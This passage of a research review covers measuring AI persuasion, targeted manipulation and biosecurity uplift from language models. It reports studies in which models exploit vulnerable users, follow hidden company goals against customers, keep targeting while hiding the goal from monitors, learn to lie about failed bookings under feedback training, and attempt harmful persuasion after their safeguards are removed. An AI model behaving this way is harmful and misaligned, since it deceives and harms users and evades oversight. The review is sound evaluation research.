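Later trials complicate the finding about facts and evidence. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people on the US minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. On tuition, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 points on average, compared with 14 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots had an advantage in length, since the median conversation contained 614 words of chatbot text.

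They used the same prompt for facts and evidence as the UK study, and compared it with a plain request to persuade. These are the effects in their second experiment, in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt for facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with one prompt and the least persuasive with the other. The exact order is uncertain because the standard errors are between 2 and 5 points. But the older GPT-4.1's score also fell in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of about 1 point. Next-token loss gives each model one number, so the resulting ranking can't be correct for both prompts.

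Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people changed their minds. Suggesting a concrete action went with larger changes, and rebutting the person's position went with smaller ones. Freeborn and colleagues found something similar in 3,051 debates on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Concession and empathy predicted more changes of mind, and direct challenges predicted fewer.

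A chatbot has more to rebut when the other person is resisting, so its rebuttals may be a result of the person's attitude rather than a cause of it. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that rebuttals backfire. This problem is typical of closed loops, and researchers have to assign a strategy at random to measure its effect.

### Slowing a model down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for success, but the models still moved people 4.6 points further.

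Most of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, whereas the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

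The experiment shows that limiting speed and length can remove 4 points of persuasive effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. The limits cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, which supports the idea that the amount of information matters. They also made the conversation less enjoyable and left people feeling less understood, though these ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned.

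Research has not consistently found AI more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between models and humans. But the studies measured a mix of attitudes, intentions, behaviour and opinions of the message, and whether a model or a person is more persuasive depends on the conditions.

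The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Many persuaders want people to do something, and a change of attitude is a proxy for that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk to 14,779 people in the UK about signing real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

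The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue changed attitudes most but increased signing least. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model combine strategies.

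With only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the effects on attitudes and signing could still be moderately related. But it makes sense that they would differ, because supporters don't need to be convinced before an effective request can get them to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the effect on signing was greatest among people who already did.

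Facts can still help if they concern the action itself. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Claude Opus 4.6 told people what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. These people gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

### Model judges

Human trials are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using models to score how persuasive a text is. When Anthropic tried this in 2024, the models' scores did not correlate well with the changes in people's ratings. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with what they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

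Part of the disagreement could come from the human data. *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic*, a forum post that reanalysed the results, points out that only three people rated each argument and that people differ in what convinces them. The post's model-based predictions were also weak, but they came close to the level of agreement between people.

For example, if two people's reactions to the same argument correlated at only 0.1, the average of three reactions would have a reliability of 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. A judge that perfectly predicted how persuasive each argument was to people in general would then correlate with the measured scores at only √0.25, or 0.5. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against a judge unless many people have rated each argument.

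On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their minds. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of these replies. Each pair answered the same post, and only one of the two replies had changed the poster's mind. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately.

Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and GPT-5.5 was right 58.9% of the time.

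The models and the people responded to some of the same things, such as longer replies and links to sources. But replies that introduced material from outside the original post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so combining several models' judgments would not remove the errors they share.

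Each of these labels records only one person's reaction. The same reply might have changed another reader's mind, which limits how well any judge could do.

AI judges look more reliable when the question is easier. In *MA²P* (2026), which describes a system for improving AI persuaders, GPT-4o-mini and two computer science students chose the better of two persuaders. Their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.549. But the students judged only which persuader seemed better, and nobody measured whether either one had changed a person's mind.

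### Simulated audiences

Testing persuasion in a conversation requires a listener who replies, whereas a judge can rate a finished text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) replaces the person with a simulated listener. The simulator splits each of the persuader's messages into separate claims, updates a network of the listener's beliefs according to the rules of probability, and then writes the listener's reply. A tester can run the same conversation hundreds of times or change one belief and see what happens, which is impossible with a real person.

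The simulated replies are only as good as the assumptions about people behind them. The researchers also ran trials with 171 people, in text and speech, and found that AI persuaders changed people's attitudes. A sample of that size is enough to detect a large effect, but checking that a simulator can distinguish two persuaders whose real effects differ by a point or two would usually take thousands of people.

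Simulated listeners that rely on a language model's own reactions are likely to make the same errors as model judges. Their reactions may also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Chen and colleagues asked their models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade.

### Predictions that learn from human trials

The more successful predictions came from data on how real people had responded. The reward model in the UK study had clear predictive value, because the open models became more persuasive when it chose their replies. It helped commercial models less, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training it also required tens of thousands of human conversations.

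In the comparison with experts, the average number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A tester could count these claims from transcripts, which takes much less work than asking people about their beliefs, though a real person still has to take part in the conversation. The 89% figure describes averages over large groups and gives little information about any one conversation.

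The count was also a good guide only to attitudes, and would have pointed a tester to the wrong strategy in the petition experiments.

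## Targeted manipulation

Two chatbots might each raise support for a bus lane by 8 points, one by explaining the traffic figures and the other by frightening people. They would appear equally persuasive in a trial that measures only the change in opinion. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine how each one persuaded people.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Suppose an airline customer tells a chatbot that money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The airline has secretly told the chatbot to promote the voucher. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason to take the voucher, which is worth $270 less. Without the airline's instruction, the same model recommended the refund in all 20 tries. This tactic differs from arguing honestly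 that the voucher arrives sooner, deceiving the customer by claiming that refunds are no longer available, or applying pressure by inventing a deadline.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish rational persuasion, manipulation and coercion by how each influences people. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves them free to think the matter over. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by misleading them or exploiting a bias. Coercion forcibly restricts their options.

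Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses disputed tactics such as guilt trips, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and constant nagging. If manipulation must bypass reason, it is hard to classify a landlord who mentions that he attends a tenant's church so that she will conclude he is honest, because he relies on her reasoning. Requiring manipulation to be hidden would exclude emotional blackmail, since a friend who threatens to sulk does so openly. *Interpersonal Manipulation* argues against the account it considers most influential, which treats manipulation as trickery, an attempt to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks they shouldn't.

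The philosopher Robert Noggle's trickery account of manipulation depends on what the influencer intends, as Werner (2024) points out in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. This makes it hard to apply to language models, since people disagree about whether models have intentions. Researchers who test models therefore look for observable signs, such as a false deadline or an appeal to guilt.

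Manipulation is targeted when a model treats a person differently because it detects signs that the person is susceptible. A model that invents deadlines for every customer is manipulative but doesn't target anyone.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 on questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked with the model for at least five turns while it argued for one side. One version of the model was told only to argue for its side and not to deceive people or make things up. The other was also told to use particular manipulative tactics.

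The researchers measured propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often the model tries to manipulate, measured as the share of its replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. Efficacy is whether people change what they believe or do, compared with people who read the cards. They counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the model's side. To measure behaviour, they offered people a petition to sign, an adviser to consult or a chance to give up or risk part of their bonus. The charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious, so nobody came to real harm.

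The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. These are the results there, with the percentages for outcomes calculated from the study's counts:

| Public policy | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
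| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |

In this domain, the instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies (propensity), but none of the differences in outcome (efficacy) between the two versions of the model was statistically significant.

Telling the model to manipulate did sometimes make a difference in finance and health. In finance, the model told to manipulate strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the people who already leaned its way or were neutral, compared with 42% for the model with only a goal and 17% for the cards. In health, it flipped 55% of opponents. The model with only a goal flipped 41%, no better than the cards, which flipped 46%. Nobody counted the tactics in these two domains, so we can't tell whether they caused the extra changes of mind.

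Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure persuasive efficacy because it includes people persuaded by good arguments. A model could therefore score well even if its manipulative tactics had no effect. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, and blaming an out-group with larger ones. But the model may have appealed to fear more often when someone was already resisting, just as chatbots in the political trials may have used more rebuttals on people who disagreed.

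The tactic counts are also uncertain because they were made by a language model that was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study did not test targeting, and it leaves research on highly personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people for future work.

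### Willingness to persuade people into harm

For some subjects, such as joining a terrorist group, it would be unethical to test how well a model persuades people. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured only whether models try. The researchers told each model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model played the user, who disagreed, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The judge agreed with the majority view of three human raters on 84% of a sample of messages.

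The test has 600 topics, from harmless opinions about cake to serious crimes. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers directly asked it to help with the same acts.

Models' willingness to attempt harmful persuasion can change quickly from one release to the next. In August 2025, Kowal, Timm and colleagues reported in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was over 50 percentage points less willing than earlier versions to attempt persuasion on extreme topics. By February 2026, the trend had reversed. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), the same group found that Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics with its reasoning set to low, and about 25% with it set to high. GPT-5.1 and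 Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10%. A reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Changing it normally leaves the model's parameters, and therefore its next-token loss, unchanged.

The chance that a conversation does harm depends on both quantities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

A model that tries to persuade people in 90% of conversations and succeeds in 1% of those attempts persuades 0.9% of people. One that tries in 5% of conversations and succeeds in 20% of those attempts persuades 1%. A tester who measured only attempts would rank these models in the wrong order. A low attempt rate may also rise, because users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, its refusals on the harmful topics almost disappeared.

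Small experiments can make propensity and efficacy look more separate than they are. Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model tried to manipulate people more than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it succeeded more. Kowal and colleagues object that the estimated odds of flipping someone's view more than doubled from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and that the error bars were too wide to settle whether the newer model was more effective. They think it probably was. The later, larger study of 10,101 people compares instructions given to a single model, so it doesn't answer their objection, which is about a difference between two models.

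### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can learn to target people without anyone telling it to. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to thousands of these users, and another language model rated the conversations as the user would. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, then updated the model to produce more responses like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second.

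In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for simulated users with problems such as gambling or smoking. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a "gameable" minority gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

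The background information described the gameable users as gullible or easily led, which may seem to make them too easy to target. Other experiments therefore used different cues, with half of the users gameable. In one, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than when they were described as gullible. In another, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

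The behaviour did not show up on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In a booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

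These experiments used only simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because the result requires only that a few real users reward harmful replies. But simulated users may respond differently from real ones over a conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users and models each became more sycophantic in response to the other, whereas models became less sycophantic when simulated users became more so. Akbulut and colleagues found about twice as many manipulative replies in simulated policy conversations as in real ones. The 75% and 20% figures therefore show that this kind of targeting is possible, but they are poor estimates of how often it would happen with the public.

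### Targeting without special training

Newer models can target people without any such training if a business gives them a goal. Jiang and colleagues tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 scenarios, each with two options, like the airline's voucher and refund. They first asked the model which option it would recommend, and kept the scenario only if it clearly preferred one. They then set the other option as the company's goal, so any shift towards it probably came from the instruction.

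To measure targeting, they wrote pairs of customer messages that differed in one sentence. One customer wrote that money was extremely tight, for instance, and the other that it was not an issue. Two language models judged whether each reply used that sentence as a reason to choose the company's option or as pressure to do so. If e is the share of replies that did, the targeting effect is

τ = (e with goal − e without goal, vulnerable customer) − (e with goal − e without goal, other customer)

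Suppose the goal raises the share from 2% to 20% for customers short of money, and from 2% to 10% for the others. Then τ is 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting the other customers' increase removes the part unrelated to vulnerability.

Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option when told to, and 12 exploited distress or money trouble to do it. These are the averages for the nine open models:

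| Instruction to the model | Replies that push the company's option | Targeting of money trouble (points) | Targeting of distress (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote the option | 54.1% | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| Promote it, but hide the goal | 26.2% | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Promote it for a reward of 100 points | 69.3% | 15.8 | 11.6 |

When told to hide the goal, the models pushed the option about half as often, but they targeted people with money trouble as much as before. Someone monitoring only the overall rate would have seen a large improvement.

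Giving a model a goal does not always lead to targeting. GPT-5.4-mini pushed the company's option in 31.3% of replies, but it exploited money trouble less than the opposite statement. GPT-6.1-sol hardly followed the instruction. The newest Gemini model in the test did target customers' weaknesses, with effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money trouble. The open models did not exploit every weakness. They used a customer's lack of knowledge less often than a customer's claim to be well informed.

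Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote in a single reply to an invented customer, so they don't know whether anyone would have followed the advice. They describe an earlier experiment with people, in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. The participants still rated these advisers as helpful. Together the experiments suggest that hidden objectives can affect people's choices and that models target weaknesses that users disclose, but neither measured how much harm this targeting adds.

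### How averages hide targeting

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible and it manipulates 80% of them, but nobody else. It then manipulates people in 0.02 × 0.80, or 1.6%, of its conversations. The chance that a tester who reads 50 random conversations finds no case is

(1 − 0.016)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.45

So nearly half of such tests would miss the problem in a chatbot that manipulates 16,000 people in every million conversations. The tester would need 186 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the tester could identify susceptible users, two conversations with them would be enough, since the chance of missing the behaviour in both is 0.2², or 4%.

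This calculation assumes that the test users resemble the real ones. If testers invent the users and none has the trait that the model responds to, they will miss the manipulation however many conversations they run. In the experiment with favourite colours, a tester would have had to think to include people who like red.

Average effects on belief can also hide large effects on a few people. In the UK political trials, personal information added an average of 0.4 points. The average would be the same if it added 20 points for 2% of people and nothing for the rest. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average doesn't rule it out.

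### Likelihood on the right conversations

One could object that likelihood would reveal targeting if testers computed it on the right conversations. They could take a conversation with a susceptible user, add a manipulative reply, and measure the probability the model assigns to that reply. If the reply is much more probable with this user than with others, the model tends to target susceptible users, and testers can detect this without waiting for a manipulative reply to appear in a random sample.

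This approach works for some kinds of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, and measures how strongly a model leans towards the user by the log ratio

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's wrong answer)]

The tester knows both answers before the test begins. *SWAY* (2026) treats sycophancy as the causal question of whether a model's output would have been different if the user had expressed a different view of the same content. A likelihood test for manipulation could make the same kind of comparison, using pairs of messages like those of Jiang and colleagues.

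But manipulation has no single wrong answer. The probability that a model manipulates a user with history h is a sum over every reply that would count:

P(manipulation | h) = Σ p(r | h), summed over all manipulative replies r

A model can manipulate a user every time and still give any one manipulative reply a tiny probability, because it can word the manipulation in many ways. A 60-token reply has a probability of less than one in 10¹⁸ if the model gives each token a probability of 0.5. Comparing the probability of one prepared reply after two different messages would not by itself show manipulation, because a reply that mentions tight finances is more likely after a message about tight finances, whether it exploits the customer or sympathises with them. Even if a tester separated these cases, the comparison would cover only the tactic in the prepared reply. Jiang and colleagues found that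 the main tactic varied with the customer's vulnerability. Models offered distressed customers emotional relief, and told those short of money that the cost was really a saving.

The same words can also be manipulative towards one person and harmless towards another. Jiang and colleagues took replies that pushed an option and swapped the customer's disclosure for its opposite. In 4,226 cases, the judges changed their minds about whether the reply was exploitative. A classifier that read both the customer's message and the reply labelled 96% of these cases correctly, while one that read only the reply could do no better than chance. Ordinary replies usually contain more clues, and a classifier that read only the reply was right on 79% of them in testing. A likelihood test would still need to specify whom each manipulative sentence is meant for.

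To use likelihood, a tester therefore needs to know both the susceptible user's history and the manipulative reply in advance. With only the history, the tester can let the model answer and read the reply, whatever tactic the model might choose. Likelihood would be more useful than this mainly when manipulative replies are too rare to appear in a reasonable number of tries. Researchers also approach that problem by extrapolating from more common behaviour.

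Sometimes the history doesn't exist in advance either. When Williams and colleagues gave both groups of users identical openings, the model could identify gameable users only from their responses to it. As on the helpline, a transcript of another model's conversation can't provide those responses.

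## Tacit procedural skill

A model that coaches a novice in a laboratory has to rely on the novice to describe what the material is doing, whereas a chatbot that manipulates someone can read that person's words directly. The novice may overlook the detail that matters or have no word for it. An experienced technician would often spot that detail at once but might struggle to explain how.

### Knowing more than one can tell

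The chemist Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the idea served a political purpose. Polanyi feared that states would take control of science, and if scientists' knowledge was too personal for a state to possess, governments had a reason to leave them alone.

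The sociologist Harry Collins provided better evidence in *The TEA Set* (1974), a study of seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new type of gas laser announced in Canada in 1970. Anyone who had made the simplest version before could make another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. A visit was often not enough, and laboratories made more visits and calls after a failed attempt.

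Rivalry explains some of this. Scientists would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything, and one of the Canadians told Collins that an article never contains enough for anyone else to do the work. But the builders also didn't know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a wire from a heavy capacitor to the laser's top electrode that had to be short. People who had visited another laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. People who worked from the circuit diagram, which fits either arrangement, naturally put the capacitor on the bench. That made the wire too long, and the laser didn't work.

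Written instructions could also make a job look harder than it was. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

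In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, because they are keeping it secret or don't realise that others lack it. The position of the capacitor is an example.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Most cyclists can't say how they keep their balance, and a beginner who read the explanation would still fall off.
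- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among people who share it. A cyclist in city traffic has to know when drivers there will give way, which varies from place to place and changes over time.

Taber (2013), reviewing the book, describes collective knowledge as located in society rather than in any one person's brain. The review's example is craft knowledge that sometimes spreads between laboratories only when people move between them. A single laboratory skill can therefore involve more than one kind of knowledge.

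### Forgetting how to build a bomb

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and perhaps nobody can, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi take the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of their designers to suggest that such knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. They conclude that if design work stopped and the old designers trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them.

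Dennis describes two cases that fit this argument. Soviet scientists had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet they needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the American project took. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory in 1952, its designers had access to everything the first laboratory had written down, but their first two tests failed. Neither case isolates the effect of tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to create a nuclear industry and the new American laboratory was trying unfamiliar designs and materials.

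The same history also limits the argument, because both the Soviet Union and the second laboratory eventually succeeded. Dennis infers that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. People running later programmes also know from the start that a bomb is possible. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) still treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament permanent, alongside changes to materials, institutions and how people think about the weapons.

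If missing skill mainly causes delays and failed attempts, an adviser could help by reducing the number of failures, even without handling the equipment. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog's argument that AI may lower technical and tacit barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian reactors. A novice working alone has less time and money for failed attempts than a state, so the same missing skill may be a bigger obstacle.

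### What written protocols leave out

A model could predict every word of an article about the laser with certainty, giving a next-token loss of zero, and still lack the information needed to place the capacitor, because the article doesn't give the length of the wire. In biology, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points to the small decisions and troubleshooting steps that methods sections leave out.

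Written records also contain more successes than failures. Suppose that a step in an experiment works on one careful attempt in five, and that researchers publish only after it has worked. Then

P(step works | published account) = 1, but P(step works | do(step)) = 0.2

A model trained only on the published accounts would wrongly expect the step to work every time, and it could not reach the lowest possible loss on them otherwise. This gap resembles the one in the earlier game with the prize and the frog, but here the records omit failures rather than the expert's knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that routine work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built from figures in scientific papers may miss.

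Longer instructions help, but only up to a point. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of pipetting, or moving small, measured amounts of liquid. The result depends on the tip's position, the liquid's thickness, the speed of the hand, and the room's temperature and humidity, and students sometimes need more than fifty attempts to get it right. Even if an author listed all these factors, the reader would still have to practise. Collins found one unusually thorough article on the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. The laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors, then decided to make the electrodes from a different material.

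Besides journal articles, language models are trained on forum posts, student theses and equipment manuals, which contain some of what the articles omit. A model may therefore be able to give more practical detail than any one protocol does, but it can't see or feel the material the user is working with.

### Adviser, novice and material

Suppose a novice baker tells a model that the bread dough is sticky. The dough may be too wet, too warm or left to rise for too long, and each problem needs a different remedy. An experienced baker would press the dough with a finger to find out which. The model can only question the novice, who has to know what to look for. If the novice adds flour between questions, the dough changes and earlier answers may no longer apply.

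The loop can fail when the novice describes the material, when the model gives advice, or when the novice acts on it. Suppose the novice mentions the crucial detail half the time, the model then gives the right advice 90% of the time, and the novice follows right advice correctly 60% of the time. If there is no other way to succeed, the success rate is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 27%

A model that always gave the right advice would raise this to only 30%. A model that knew no more but asked better questions, so that the crucial detail came up 90% of the time, would raise it to 49%. A written test that includes the crucial detail in the question measures only how often the model gives the right advice, which is 90% here. Next-token loss on a troubleshooting manual also measures only this, and less directly.

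People could also succeed without the model, so safety researchers want to know its uplift, which is how much it improves people's performance. The usual comparison group has internet access but no language models.

### Multiple-choice tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) is the least expensive way to measure hazardous knowledge. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity at a cost of more than $200,000. To avoid publishing dangerous information, they asked about topics that lead up to it, are closely related to it or form part of it, and removed sensitive material.

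A tester can score WMDP without having the model write anything, by checking whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. This makes WMDP the closest of the biological tests to next-token loss. It also suits its developers' purpose of checking whether a method had removed hazardous knowledge from a model.

High scores on the biology questions are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open models. Llama 4 Maverick got 86.4% right and gpt-oss-120b 86.3%, where guessing would get about 25%. Code World Model got 78.1% even though Meta built it for programming, so the questions probably measure broad scientific background more than anything specific to laboratory work. A low score would be more informative, because a model without that background is unlikely to be a good coach unless it can look things up.

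### Troubleshooting questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio released in 2025, is closer to practical lab work. Test-takers must work out why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it, though the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, it has 322 questions, and three dozen leading experts averaged only 22% on the portions they took. By May 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

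Many of the questions include a picture, because people often diagnose a failed experiment by looking at it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full test, 172 of which need images. A developer who tests a model on text alone therefore drops more than 60% of the questions.

Novices also do much better on these questions with a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with only the internet and 27.7% when they also had language models. Across all the study's tests, which were done entirely on computers, models multiplied the odds of a right answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). In a separate study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. These odds ratios are larger than the corresponding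 ratios of success rates. If 10% of people succeeded without a model, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would mean that 34% succeeded with one, which is 3.4 times as many.

The 27.7% is only about half of what the latest models scored alone. Differences between the models may explain part of the gap, but novices can also ask the wrong question or disbelieve a good answer. On some other tests, novices with models did as well as models alone, or better.

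Whoever wrote each of these questions knew which facts were relevant. In a laboratory, nobody picks the relevant facts in advance, and a novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help with the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without models. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience in the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions.

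Seventy-six people could use the internet but not language models, and 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. All the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

The five tasks were measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instruction beyond safety training, and let them try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus).

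The table shows the laboratory results alongside novices' scores on written tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is similar to the virology test but covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
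| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Laboratory: all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The written tests and laboratory work had different participants, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit the same people would lose in the laboratory. But the contrast is large. Using models raised scores on the virology questions more than fivefold, whereas four people with models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with five without.

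The trial had too few successes to rule out a substantial effect. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the work was much harder than they expected. If models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with completion rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

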